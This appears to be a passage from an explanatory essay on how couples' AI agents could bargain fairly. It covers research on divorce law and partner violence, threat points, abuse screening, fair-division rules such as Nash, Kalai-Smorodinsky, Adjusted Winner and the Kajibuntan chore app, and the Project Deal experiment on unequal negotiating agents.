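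The same reform may have reduced suicide among women. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2006) compared 36 states and the District of Columbia, which had introduced unilateral divorce at different times, with 14 states whose rules did not change. Over the 20 years after the reform, the female suicide rate was 8 to 10% lower on average, and the effect grew with time. The decline was concentrated among women aged 25 to 65. Stevenson and Wolfers found no clear effect on men, and no sign that women's suicides had begun to fall before the reform. But when they allowed each state its own long-term trend, the estimates became too imprecise to rule out that the reform had no effect.

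Their results for violence are less secure. Between surveys in 1976 and 1985, the share of couples in which the husband had been violent in the past year fell by 1.7 percentage points in the reforming states and rose by 2.5 points in the others. The difference is about a third of the average rate of 11.7%. However, 31 states had already changed their laws by 1976, so the surveys largely missed the change. They also covered only couples who lived together, so the measured rate would fall if violent marriages simply ended. The number of women murdered by partners fell by about 10%, but Stevenson and Wolfers acknowledge that the decline may have started before the laws changed.

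Unilateral divorce strengthens the bargaining position of whichever spouse is more willing to leave, so it can help some wives and harm others. In the money example that spouse is Ben, while in a violent marriage it is often the victim. Chiappori, Fortin and Lacroix counted requiring mutual consent as favourable to wives, which is reasonable for a wife like Ana, who would lose money by divorcing.

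Wages can also change a spouse's alternatives. Aizer (2010), in *The Gender Wage Gap and Domestic Violence*, used shifts in demand for workers in industries that mainly employ women to isolate changes in women's potential earnings that were unrelated to their own marriages. Violence against women fell where the wage gap between men and women narrowed. The narrowing in California between 1990 and 2003 explains about 9% of the decline in women's hospital admissions for assault.

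### When better alternatives bring more violence

Later research has found that violence can also rise when women's alternatives improve. Mexican states began to allow unilateral divorce in 2008. *Divorce laws and intimate partner violence* (Garcia-Ramos, 2021) found no change in violence against women at first, but a rise of 3.7 percentage points in the longer term. The University of Passau, where Garcia-Ramos worked, put the increase at 21% six to eight years after the reform. *Don't Leave Me Alone* (Calabresi, 2024), which used more recent data and a different statistical method, estimated a smaller increase of 7.2%, only in physical violence and only five to nine years after the reform.

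The rise Calabresi found occurred mainly among women who stayed married, especially those who had finished primary or secondary school, lived in cities or did not belong to an indigenous group. Because these women would probably find it easier to leave, some husbands may have used violence to prevent a divorce. Others may have been reacting to a loss of status, which researchers call *backlash*. Both explanations are plausible because the reform also affected married women's employment and say in decisions.

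Bobonis, Castro and Morales (2020) studied another Mexican reform, a set of laws that made partner violence a ground for divorce. Annual divorce rates rose by 55%, mostly among couples with a history of violence. A better alternative to staying protects a woman most reliably if she can use it, and if she can't, a partner who learns about it may become more dangerous.

*Economic policy and psychological violence* (Rebollo-Sanz and Rodríguez-Planas, 2026) examined a 22% rise in Spain's minimum wage in 2019, which affected more women than men. Among women likely to be in minimum-wage jobs, psychological violence rose by 42%, while physical and sexual violence did not change. Women's employment fell slightly and their partners' rose, which may have reduced many of the women's bargaining power. But among women whose partners were five years older, violence rose without a fall in the women's employment,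 which suggests backlash or violence used for control. The survey had no wage data, so the researchers had to predict which women the reform affected. The wording of the survey's answer options also changed between the two rounds they compared.

More influence at home may carry a similar risk. *Women's empowerment and intimate partner violence among pregnant women in Northern Ghana* found more physical violence among women with more say in household decisions. The study cannot show which came first, and households in rural Ghana differ in many ways from a couple with two AI agents. Still, Ana's agent should not assume that winning more for her always leaves her better off. It should also not tell Ben's agent that she has found a flat or could support herself unless she asks it to. Revealing this is dangerous in some homes, even though bargaining theory treats it as an advantage to display.

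### Whether a fair agreement may reflect threats

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite raised the ethical problem in a 1955 lecture on game theory. Two musicians, Luke and Matthew, live in adjoining rooms with thin walls and have the same hour free each evening. Luke plays the piano and Matthew the trumpet, and each would most like to play while the other is silent. If both play, Luke suffers more, because he would rather neither of them played, while Matthew prefers the noise to silence. Braithwaite recommended that Matthew play on 26 of every 43 evenings and Luke on the other 17. Matthew gets more evenings because failing to agree would be less bad for him.

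The default can also affect how a couple splits the washing up. Suppose a week of clean dishes is worth 9 points to Ana and 5 to Ben, and each evening of washing up takes 1 point from whoever does it. If nobody washes up without an agreement, both get 0 points when negotiations fail, which is their threat point. When Ana washes up on w of the seven evenings, she gains 9 − w and Ben gains 5 − (7 − w), or w − 2. The Nash rule makes these gains equal, so Ana washes up on 5.5 evenings a week. She does more because dirty dishes bother her more, even though Ben has never threatened anything. If their default were a rota of 3.5 evenings each, neither could do better without making the other worse off, so the rota would stay in place.

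One could defend the unequal split by saying that Ana gets more out of a clean kitchen, but John Rawls rejected this kind of reasoning as an account of justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined that Matthew was a drummer who did not care whether Luke played, in which case Braithwaite's method would let Matthew drum every evening. Rawls thought the method lacked a morally acceptable starting point, and that dividing goods by *threat advantage*, or how well each person can withstand a failure to agree, was not a conception of justice at all.

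The philosopher David Gauthier tried to supply that starting point in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He kept bargaining as the basis of fairness but excluded whatever people had gained by making others worse off. In one of his stories, slaves agree to keep serving their masters if the masters stop using force. Without that force, the former slaves have no reason to keep the agreement. Gauthier concluded that a bargain must start from what each side would have had without coercion.

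In the money example, Ben can gain from coercion if it lowers Ana's fallback by more than his own. Suppose he can make uncooperative life $600 worse for Ana, for instance by hiding the car keys whenever she has to get to work, at a cost of $200 to himself. The fallbacks become $1,700 for Ana and $2,500 for Ben, and Ana's share falls from $2,800 to $2,600. Ben gains $200 a month without having to hide the keys. *Domestic Abuse* (2011), a theoretical model, describes a more lasting version in which men use violence to keep their partners out of work. A partner without a job also has less to live on after leaving. If an agent treated her fallback as a neutral fact, the man would get a larger share because of his violence.

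Binmore replies to Rawls and Gauthier that a fair agreement must also hold without an outside enforcer. Ben may approve of the equal split at $3,000 each, but he would be $400 better off divorced. If he leaves, Ana gets $1,600, when she could have kept $2,600 by conceding $400. An agreement that ignores lawful alternatives can therefore hurt the person it was meant to protect. Rawls and Gauthier can accept Binmore's point as a prediction about Ben's behaviour without accepting that Ben deserves the extra $400.

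A household agent can use the threat point and the outside option for different purposes, so it does not have to resolve the whole dispute. It can start from a fair default that both partners chose and treat the freedom to leave as a limit on what they will accept. It leaves threats of harm out of both calculations. With the equal fallbacks, Ana and Ben start at $3,000 each, and the agent departs from that only if Ben, asked in private, would really rather leave than accept it.

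Ben usually would not leave. If his agent calculated the $3,400 from his salary and local rents, it left out the value of Ana's company. If that is worth $500 a month to him, his alternative is worth $2,900, and the equal split holds. If he would still leave, his agent can ask for $3,400 but has no claim to the $3,900 he would get with divorce as the threat point. Ana should then be told plainly that Ben is considering leaving, rather than have her agent quietly accept a smaller share to keep him.

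### Defaults for different decisions

The partners should set a default before they know whom it will favour. Ana and Ben could agree on the list below when they set up their agents, and change it later only if both consent.

| Decision | If the agents do not agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the car | Equal hours, with first choice alternating each week | Ignores urgent needs |
| Housework | A rota with equal time for each partner | Ignores unequal hours of paid work |
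| Monthly budget | The last budget continues for three months, then equal personal allowances after fixed bills | Rewards delay for up to three months |
| Large purchases | No purchase from joint money | Favours the partner who wants to save |
| Moving, medical care or having a child | The agents stop and the partners decide themselves | An outside deadline may decide for them |

Keeping things as they are favours whoever likes the present arrangement, even though it often looks neutral. If the old budget continued indefinitely, a partner who gained from it could instruct their agent to refuse every proposal. The three-month limit removes most of that advantage. Equal allowances may not be right either, for example if one partner has high medical costs, but a dissatisfied partner at least has a reason to negotiate.

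In the job offer example, what happens if the couple does not agree settles the question before the bargaining begins. If Ana's prospective employer wants an answer by Friday and they have not agreed, the offer lapses. The result is S, staying without the job, which Ben scores at 95 and Ana at 20. He scores no other option above 57, so his agent could secure S by delaying. If instead Ana could accept and move without his consent, the fallback would be P, the new city, which she scores at 90, and she would have no reason to compromise.

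A better default would be one that both partners can live with but neither much likes. Both earlier gave a score of 50 to Ana taking the job and commuting every day. Suppose they agree to do this if they have not settled by Friday. P is then worse than the default for Ben, and S is worse for Ana. Q, the town in between, gives gains of 10 and 5, and R, staying with part-time remote work, gives 6 and 7. The product of the gains is 50 for Q and 42 for R, so the Nash rule selects Q. The commuting should have a fixed end date, because Ana's position may improve once she has started the job.

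The agents also need a rule for proposals that contain threats. Ben's agent may say that he would rather cook for himself than accept a proposed rota, because that is what he would do without a deal, but it must not threaten to cancel Ana's phone, take her bank card or tell her family something private. A useful test is whether the act would leave her worse off than if Ben stopped cooperating on the matter in dispute. Her agent should reject any proposal that depends on such an act, leave the default in place and tell her privately. If Ben then asks for the same terms without the threat, her agent should still not treat them as an ordinary offer, because Ana already knows what he is prepared to do.

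### Screening for abuse and a safe way to decline

No default makes negotiation fair if one partner is afraid of the other. Family mediators have faced this problem for decades. Under American model standards from 2001, they should make a reasonable effort to screen for domestic abuse before they agree to mediate, and should keep watching for it afterwards. If they find it, they may hold separate sessions, let a lawyer or supporter attend, refer the person to specialist services, or end the mediation in a way that protects the person.

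A household agent should screen each partner for abuse alone, before it collects any preferences and again at intervals, using questions about specific acts. In the American surveys used by Stevenson and Wolfers, respondents reported how couples settled conflicts, including acts such as slapping or throwing things, whether or not they regarded them as abuse. The Spanish survey used by Rebollo-Sanz and Rodríguez-Planas had about 20 questions, including some about humiliation and threats to people close to the respondent. It also makes sense to ask about control, such as whether Ana has to ask for money, whether Ben reads her messages, and whether she would be afraid to refuse a proposal.

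Both partners need to be asked the questions, because in the American surveys wives were about as likely as husbands to have been violent in the past year. However, assaults by men were seven times as likely as assaults by women to cause injuries that needed medical care.

The screen will make mistakes. At the average rate in those surveys, 117 of every 1,000 couples have a violent husband. If the screen detects 80% of these cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other couples, it will correctly flag about 94 couples, wrongly flag 88, and miss 23. Nearly half of the warnings would be wrong, so the agent should not accuse anyone or contact the police on its own initiative. Because the screen will also miss cases, the agent should repeat the questions and let either partner stop at any time. Answers typed on a shared tablet, or spoken while the other partner is in the next room, are very unreliable.

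Declining to negotiate is risky too. If Ben's agent is told that Ana has withdrawn for safety reasons, Ben will know what she said. Even a vague refusal reveals her answers if the system refuses only after someone reports abuse. The system therefore needs a standard notice that it also sends for ordinary reasons, such as missing information, an expired deadline or a decision outside the agents' authority. The notice would say that automatic negotiation is unavailable for this decision and that the default applies. This would be true in every case and would not name the partner who had stopped the talks. The system could also occasionally pause negotiations at random to make the notice less revealing, with little inconvenience to couples who have reasonable defaults.

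The default must be safe. Continuing the last budget does not help Ana if Ben controls the only account, so the couple's initial settings should guarantee each partner some money of their own, a phone and a means of transport. The agents should not be able to negotiate over these. The system should not put answers to screening questions in the household's shared records. It should store them only if the person wants a copy, and only in a place the other partner cannot open. It can offer the number of a domestic abuse service and warn that the call may appear on the phone bill.

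If Ana reports abuse, her agent should stop bargaining for a better share and ask what she wants to do next, which may be nothing for now. *Women's economic independence and physical intimate partner violence (IPV) during separation* describes the link between a woman's own resources and violence as ambiguous, partly because women differ in their ability to end a relationship before the conflict escalates. An agent cannot judge from a calendar and a bank balance whether it is safe for her to leave this week. A trained advocate can help her plan. Until she has that help, the agent should do nothing that tells Ben she is thinking about leaving.

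## Choosing the rule that combines the preferences

A default determines what happens if Ana and Ben's agents cannot agree. When several options would leave both of them better off than the default, the agents also need a rule for picking one. In the job decision, the threat point is 0 for both partners, so each score is also a gain over having no agreement. Between them, four well-known rules select three different options.

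| Rule | P: move to the new city | Q: town in between | R: stay, part-time remote work | S: stay, decline the job | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 120 | 115 | 113 | 115 | P |
| Highest product (Nash) | 2,700 | 3,300 | 3,192 | 1,900 | Q |
| Highest lower share of own best (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | 32% | 58% | 60% | 22% | R |
| Highest lower score (worse-off partner first) | 30 | 55 | 56 | 20 | R |

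The third row shows the lower of the two partners' scores, each as a share of that partner's best score. Q gives Ana 67% of her best score and Ben 58% of his, so its entry is 58%.

Only the sum picks an option that leaves one partner with a low score. The other three rules choose a compromise, and the margin between Q and R is small. If Ana had scored Q at 58 instead of 60, the product of Q's scores would be 3,190, and the Nash rule would choose R as well. Ana answered the gamble question twice, a week apart, and her answers put Q at 60 and at 55. Asking her again could therefore matter more than choosing among these three rules.

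### The weighted sum

This rule maximises the sum used in the collective model,

μ × a + (1 − μ) × b.

In 1955, John Harsanyi gave the main argument for ranking options by a weighted sum of the partners' utilities. Suppose the household and each partner choose between gambles consistently enough for expected utility to describe their choices. Suppose also that the household is indifferent between two options whenever both partners are. Harsanyi proved that the household must then rank options by such a sum. The theorem does not determine the weights, and choosing them requires comparing Ana's utility scale with Ben's.

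The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to judging a group's gambles as if the group were one person. Suppose the couple has one concert ticket, worth 100 to whoever gets it. The sum is 100 whether Ana takes the ticket or they toss a coin for it, so the two options tie under the rule, though most people would think the coin toss fairer.

A more practical weakness is the one the job decision exposed, that no weights lead to Q or R. The weighted sums show why:

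- P: 30 + 60μ
- Q: 55 + 5μ
- R: 57 − μ
- S: 95 − 75μ

Q beats P only if μ is below 0.45 and beats S only if μ is above 0.5, so it can never beat both. Neither can R, which would need μ to be both below 0.44 and above 0.51. As μ passes 0.48, Ana's score jumps from 20 to 90.

*Portfolio Choice of Spouses with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences over Shared Household Consumption* (Aliyev, 2026) repeats the usual claim that varying the weights reaches every efficient outcome. That holds for investments, the paper's subject, but not for these four options.

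Adding up the partners' valuations works best when the partner who gains can compensate the other. If a bigger desk is worth $300 to Ben and losing the space is as bad for Ana as losing $100, he can pay her $200 and both are better off. Without the payment, the bigger desk still has the higher total, but Ana is worse off.

### The Nash rule

The Nash rule maximises the product of the gains, (a − a₀) × (b − b₀). It is the only rule that meets a set of four conditions, the most disputed of which is that removing an unchosen option must not change the choice. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, calls this contraction independence.

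To prove that only the product meets all four conditions, *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) first rescales both utilities so that the threat point is 0 and the outcome with the highest product gives each person exactly 1. No available outcome can then have utilities that sum to more than 2, because mixing a little of it with the outcome (1, 1) would give a product above 1. The available outcomes therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set whose sums are all at most 2. In that larger set, efficiency and equal treatment require the choice of (1, 1). Since (1, 1) is also available in the original set, contraction independence requires the same choice there. Undoing the rescaling does not change which outcome is chosen.

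The mixing step assumes that people can agree on a lottery between two outcomes. If Ana and Ben refuse lotteries, they can still use the product to choose among their four options, but this proof no longer shows that the product is the only rule that meets the conditions.

The main objection to the Nash rule for couples is that it gives cautious people less. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing a $600 refund and get nothing if they disagree. If every dollar counts the same for both, each gets $300. But if Ben's utility is the square root of his share, so that the first dollars matter most to him, the product of their utilities is highest when he gets $200 and Ana gets $400. Kıbrıs shows the same shift from a half to a third in an example about tariffs, and cites a general proof that a bargainer gains when the other side becomes more averse to risk. This is plausible as a prediction, because someone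 who fears ending up with nothing will settle for less, but it is hard to defend as a standard of fairness between partners.

Dropping the equal-treatment condition gives the weighted version used in the fertility model. A couple could use it to give more say to the partner with more at stake, but they would have to agree on the weights first.

### The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule

Critics of contraction independence argue that an option can be relevant even if nobody chooses it. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced that condition with another and found that a different rule follows. It selects the efficient outcome at which

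(a − a₀) ÷ (a* − a₀) = (b − b₀) ÷ (b* − b₀),

where a* is the best Ana could get from any option that Ben would accept over no agreement, and b* is the same for Ben. Each partner thus gets the same fraction of the most they could have hoped for. With fixed options the fractions rarely match, so an agent can choose the option whose lower fraction is highest, as in the table.

Under the replacement condition, Ben should not end up worse off when new options raise what he could get at given levels of Ana's utility and leave her best outcome unchanged. The Nash rule can violate this. Suppose one option gives Ana 100 and Ben 0, another gives her 0 and him 100, and a compromise gives each of them 75. The Nash rule picks the compromise, with a product of 5,625. If a fourth option then gives Ana 100 and Ben 70, its product is 7,000, so the rule switches to it and Ben loses 5 points. The Kalai-Smorodinsky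 rule stays with the compromise, because it gives both of them at least 75% of their best outcome, while the new option gives Ben only 70% of his. Ben may well think that giving up 5 points so that Ana can gain 25 is what partners do, in which case he should prefer the Nash rule here.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule depends on options that the couple will never choose. Suppose Ana's present employer is closing, so she can no longer turn down the offer and carry on as before (S). Ben's best score falls from 95 to 57. The rule then switches from R to Q, because Q gives Ana 67% of her best score and R gives her 62%, while Ben gets at least 96% of his from either. The Nash rule selects Q with or without S.

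Nash defended that stability by arguing that two people who think an outcome fair should be willing to rule out others in advance. One objection is that S matters because Ben gave up 40 points by accepting Q when S was available, but would give up only 2 without it. This objection is reasonable if S was a real possibility, but a rule that took S into account would also give each partner a reason to keep an extreme favourite on the list.

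### The worse-off partner first

This rule maximises the smaller of the two gains, a − a₀ and b − b₀. If two options tie, it chooses the one with the greater larger gain. Kalai showed in 1977 that, when outcomes can vary smoothly, equalising the gains is the only approach that treats people in identical positions alike, never passes over an outcome better for everyone, and never makes anyone worse off because new options appear.

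However, the rule's choice depends on how people use the scale. If Ben had doubled all his scores by using a scale from 0 to 200, the lower score would be 60 for both P and Q and 56 for R, so R would lose. The rule can also give up a large gain for one person to avoid a small loss for the other. If another town scored 95 for Ana and 55 for Ben, it would lose to R because its lower score is 55 and R's is 56. Choosing R over that town would give Ana 39 fewer points and Ben only 2 more.

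The rule therefore fits basic needs better than general happiness. If a new baby wakes the couple every night, their agents can compare hours of sleep without comparing the partners' scales. It is sensible to give the next free hour to whoever has slept less, even if the other partner would enjoy it more.

### Chance and taking turns

Q and R lose under every weighted sum because some lotteries between P and S give both partners a higher expected score than either compromise does. For example, a 58% chance of P gives Ana an expected score of 60.6 and Ben 57.3, and any chance of P between about 57.2% and 58.4% also beats both compromises. If lotteries count as options, Q and R are no longer efficient, and the rules give different answers.

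| Rule, with lotteries allowed | Chance of P | Ana's expected score | Ben's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 100% | 90 | 30 |
| Nash | 59% | 61.2 | 56.8 |
| Worse-off partner first | 56% | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 53% | 57.2 | 60.4 |

The three rules that chose between Q and R now all select a lottery and differ only in the odds. Bargaining theorists regard lotteries as normal. Nash wrote that a fair bargain might consist of using chance to decide who gains, and Kıbrıs gives the example of a couple tossing a coin to choose between the park and the movies.

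A coin toss is fine for one Sunday but a poor way to decide where to live. After the draw, either Ana has turned down the job and lives with an outcome she scores at 20, or Ben has moved and lives with one he scores at 30, possibly for years, so neither experiences the expected score of 60.6. Whoever loses has good reason to reopen the question, and the agents cannot force anyone to move. The scores also cover only the four outcomes and leave out how it feels to give up a career because of a random draw. The lottery improves on Q by only 0.6 points for Ana and 2.3 for Ben, which is less than the error in their scores. If the couple wants to use chance, they could toss a coin between Q and R, where neither can lose more than four points.

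For decisions that recur, taking turns brings most of the advantage without the risk. Suppose Ana and Ben argue every Saturday about how to spend the day. Ana's plan scores 90 for her and 30 for Ben, his plan scores 20 for her and 95 for him, and a compromise scores 60 for her and 55 for him. If they follow Ana's plan on six Saturdays out of ten and Ben's on the other four, she averages 62 and he averages 56, so both do better than if they compromised every time. Both can also see whose turn is next, and they can make up a missed turn.

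Strict alternation works badly when the stakes vary. If Ana barely cares about the Saturday that is her turn, but Ben's brother is visiting that day, the agents should be able to swap turns. A record of swaps prevents one partner from always being the flexible one. Turn-taking also assumes that the partner who goes second will get their turn, which is safer to assume about next Saturday than about a promise to move back in five years.

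### Dividing belongings and other goods

Some decisions involve dividing a set of items. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed a procedure called Adjusted Winner for two people who need to do this. Each person secretly distributes 100 points over the items. NYU's *Adjusted Winner* website illustrates the procedure with Bob and Carol, who are divorcing.

| Item | Bob's points | Carol's points |
|---|---|---|
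| Home | 30 | 20 |
| Retirement account | 40 | 50 |
| Summer cottage | 10 | 15 |
| Investments | 10 | 10 |
| Other | 10 | 5 |

Every item first goes to whoever gave it more points. Carol gets the retirement account and the cottage, worth 65 points to her, and Bob gets the home and the other items, worth 40 to him. He also gets the tied investments because he is behind, which brings him to 50. Carol must now pass something to Bob, starting with the item for which the ratio of her points to his is lowest. That is the retirement account, at 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25, against 1.5 for the cottage. If Bob gets a fraction p of the account, their totals are equal when

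50 + 40p = 15 + 50(1 − p),

so p is one sixth. Each ends up with 56.67 points.

*The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) proves that Adjusted Winner is the only procedure that splits at most one item, is efficient and gives the two people equal totals. The procedure is also *envy-free*, meaning that neither person would prefer the other's share. The paper shows that using it is equivalent to maximising the lower of the two totals, so Adjusted Winner prioritises the worse-off person, as measured on a scale that gives each person 100 points. Because each person's best outcome is also worth 100 points, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the same division.

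Applied to the same points, the Nash rule would instead give Carol 97.5% of the retirement account, leaving her with 63.75 points and Bob with 51. The product of their points rises from 3,211 to 3,251 because each part of the account that stays with Carol is worth more to her than to Bob. Bob would still have slightly more than half of what he values, but he might reasonably ask why Carol should get nearly 13 points more.

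Aziz and colleagues report in their abstract that people have used the procedure in divorce settlements, but in their introduction they say only that some people advocate it for that purpose. Its guarantees hold only if participants assign their points honestly. It also assumes that the value of a set of items is the sum of their separate values, which is false if the cottage is worth little without the car to reach it. The last item must also be divisible, and a retirement account is easier to divide than a dog.

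Couples who stay together can use the procedure on issues as well as objects, as the NYU site suggests. Ana and Ben might each assign points to several questions that come with the move, such as who picks the flat, whose parents they visit at Christmas and who gets the spare room as an office. Each would then get their way on what matters most to them.

### Dividing chores

Chores need a different method. For goods that people cannot split, maximising the product of utilities produces an efficient division with little envy, as *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Chores* notes in its 2020 account of earlier work. For burdens, the same formula fails. Minimising the product would let one partner do everything, because the other's burden would be 0 and so would the product. Maximising it would tend to give each chore to whoever hates it more. (The earlier washing-up example avoided this because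 both partners gained from having clean dishes.)

Igarashi and Yokoyama (2023), in *Kajibuntan*, describe a web app that handles chores for couples. Users choose from 52 chores, enter how long each takes them, and mark whether they like it, dislike it or feel neutral. The app multiplies the time by 1 for a liked chore, 2 for a neutral one and 3 for a disliked one. For Ana and Ben, who take equally long over everything, the result might be this:

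| Chore | Minutes a week | Ana's burden | Ben's burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 180 | 180 (likes) | 360 (neutral) |
| Cleaning | 120 | 360 (dislikes) | 240 (neutral) |
| Laundry | 60 | 120 (neutral) | 120 (neutral) |
| Food shopping | 60 | 180 (dislikes) | 60 (likes) |
| Total | 420 | 840 | 780 |

The app uses a version of Adjusted Winner for chores that can't be split. It picks one partner at random, say Ben, and gives him every chore. Then it moves chores to Ana one at a time, starting with those that are least burdensome to her relative to him. Cooking goes first, with a ratio of 180 ÷ 360, and laundry second. Ana now has 36% of her total burden and Ben has 38% of his. Moving the cleaning would take Ana to 79%, so the app stops. Neither partner envies the other, because neither has more than half of the total burden by their own estimate.

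Chores can't always be divided so that neither partner envies the other. If there are only two chores, and both partners hate them but one takes far longer, whoever gets the longer one will envy the other partner. The app makes a weaker guarantee, that any envy a partner feels would disappear if one chore were removed from their list. It also guarantees that no other division would lighten one partner's burden without adding to the other's.

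Ana works four hours a week under this plan and Ben three. The app treats this as fair because she likes cooking, and a couple may agree. *From sharing household chores to social structure*, from JST, the Japanese science agency that supported the project, explains that giving people the same number of chores does not feel fair when their strengths and tastes differ. But Ana may have come to like cooking because nobody else ever cooked, so the agent should show the hours next to the burdens.

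The percentages also avoid comparing the partners' feelings. If Ana disliked every chore and Ben liked every chore, her burdens would all be three times his, but her share of her own total would not change, so she would get no less work. For the same reason, a partner who takes twice as long over every chore gets no relief.

The evidence from users is encouraging but limited. After a Japanese television programme featured the app in May 2022, it attracted almost 13,000 visitors. Igarashi and Yokoyama received 131 answers to their questionnaire, and about 60% of these users found the app useful for discussing chores. The respondents were only about 1% of visitors, probably the more interested ones, and the researchers do not report whether anyone divided chores differently afterwards. The University of Tokyo's *Designing algorithm to split chores, create harmony in the home* (2025) reports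 that some users found the input too complicated or the list of chores too detailed. In early tests, people also struggled with the idea of a burden score, so the app asks about time and liking separately.

An agent that already reads both calendars could fill in much of this for the couple. It would not solve another problem the researchers found, which is that some chores belong together. In the example, Ana cooks and Ben shops, even though the cook knows what is missing from the fridge. If the couple treats cooking and shopping as one chore, the same method assigns both to Ana and leaves Ben with the cleaning and laundry. Ana's share rises to 43% and Ben's to 46%, so both are worse off by this measure, and combining the chores is worthwhile only if it saves enough time.

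### Savings when one partner is more cautious

Investments raise a separate problem because both partners live with the same result, but one may mind losses more than the other. Aliyev shows that a household maximising a weighted sum with fixed weights can take more risk when one spouse becomes more cautious.

In Aliyev's simplest example, a couple chooses between a certain $5 worth of something both enjoy and a gamble with a 90% chance of $1 and a 10% chance of $60. Each person's utility from c dollars is

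c^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ),

where a higher γ means more caution. Let Ana be the bold one, with a γ of 0.08, and give the partners equal weights. A positive number in the table means that someone prefers the gamble.

| Ben's γ | Ana's utility difference | Ben's utility difference | Sum | Household's choice | Certain amount Ben finds as good as the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | +0.90 | +0.90 | +1.80 | Gamble | $6.03 |
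| 0.8 | +0.90 | −1.26 | −0.36 | Certain $5 | $1.82 |
| 8 | +0.90 | −0.13 | +0.77 | Gamble | $1.02 |

Ben dislikes the gamble more in the last row than in the row above it, as the dollar amounts show. But his higher γ also shrinks the numbers the formula produces for him, so his objection counts for less in the sum and Ana gets her way.

Wealth can have a similar effect. The weighted sum moves towards the bolder spouse's preferred investments as the couple grows richer, even if that spouse has a weight of only 0.001, and towards the more cautious spouse's as they grow poorer. In these formulas, recording the same savings in thousands of dollars instead of dollars has the same effect as a change in wealth, so a programmer's choice of unit could determine whose attitude to risk prevails.

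Aliyev's remedy measures the spouses' attitudes to risk in money. For any mix of investments, it compares how much the cautious spouse would pay to make the mix slightly safer with how much the bold spouse would need as compensation. The household chooses the mix at which the two amounts, each multiplied by that spouse's weight, are equal. The result is efficient, and if either spouse becomes more cautious, the household always takes less risk. A single investor whose γ was the weighted average of the spouses' would choose nearly the same mix. Dividing each Pareto weight by that spouse's utility from an extra dollar also gives nearly the same answer.

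The next table uses a risky investment that returns 10% more than a safe one on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. Ana's γ is 4 and the weights are equal. The last column uses the averaging shortcut.

| Ben's γ | Savings at risk under the weighted sum | Savings at risk under the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62% | about 63% |
| 6 | 57% | about 50% |
| 10 | 60% | about 36% |

The choice of formula also affects estimates of who has power. An Australian study by Gu, Peng and Zhang (2024) estimated that husbands have 60% of the bargaining power over investments and wives 40%. It assumed in effect that couples average the shares they would each put at risk, whereas Aliyev's approach averages their risk aversion. Suppose Ana alone would put 62.5% at risk, Ben alone 25%, and together they choose 40%. Averaging the shares gives Ana, the less risk-averse partner, a weight of 0.4, while averaging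 risk aversion gives her 0.63. Since men are on average less risk-averse, Aliyev concludes that the Australian study overstates women's power.

Aliyev finds that the Nash rule can also respond the wrong way when the threat points are not zero, so switching to it is not a reliable fix. Nobody has tried the proposed remedy on real couples, and it assumes that the spouses agree on the likely returns and will stick to the plan. Still, a household agent can easily apply the main lesson by estimating each partner's risk aversion separately and averaging the two, instead of adding up utilities.

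### Matching rules to decisions

Ana and Ben don't need one rule for everything. As with the defaults, they could agree on a list like this one in advance.

| Decision | Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases where one partner can compensate the other | Highest sum, in dollars | The partner who gains actually pays |
| The car, the television, weekend plans | Taking turns, with swaps | Turns of similar value and a record of swaps |
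| A holiday or another single choice of moderate importance | Nash rule | A default that both accept |
| A hobby budget, when one partner could use far more of it | Kalai-Smorodinsky rule | Realistic best outcomes for both |
| Sleep, health and other basic needs | Worse-off partner first | A common measure, such as hours |
| Belongings, or several separate issues at once | Adjusted Winner | One item that the couple can split |
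| Chores | Kajibuntan's method | A full list of chores, with hours shown next to burdens |
| Joint savings | Average of the partners' risk aversion | Separate questions to each partner |
| Moving, a career change or having a child | None; the agents show what each rule would choose | Partners who make the decision themselves |

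## Keeping the negotiation even when agents differ in ability and information

These rules all assume that both partners report their scores honestly. If their personal agents haggle instead of applying a rule, the result also depends on how well each agent negotiates. Project Deal, an experiment in which Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, measured how much a better negotiator is worth and whether people notice when the other side has one.

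### A market with unequal agents

Each participant had a budget of $100. The agents posted items, haggled and closed deals on Slack. Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel, with the same people and the same items. In two copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant's agent was equally likely to use Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants learned about the difference in models only after completing a survey. They exchanged goods only on the terms reached in one of the all-Opus markets.

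Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People also completed about two more deals with Opus. Anthropic randomly assigned the models but not the deals, so the price gap may partly reflect Opus agents finding more eager buyers.

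Participants then rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Participants had seen their results from all four markets by then, but did not know which model had produced which. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Chance could easily produce that split, but a sample of 28 could also miss a fairly strong preference. A few dollars may not have mattered much to Anthropic's staff. Still, if a couple checks their agents only by whether each deal feels fair, they could miss a gap of this size.

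### What people pass on to their agents

In Project Deal, as in Project Swap, participants' instructions appeared to matter less than the model. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. After Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the instruction had no significant effect on sale prices. Buyers who gave the same instruction did not pay less either.

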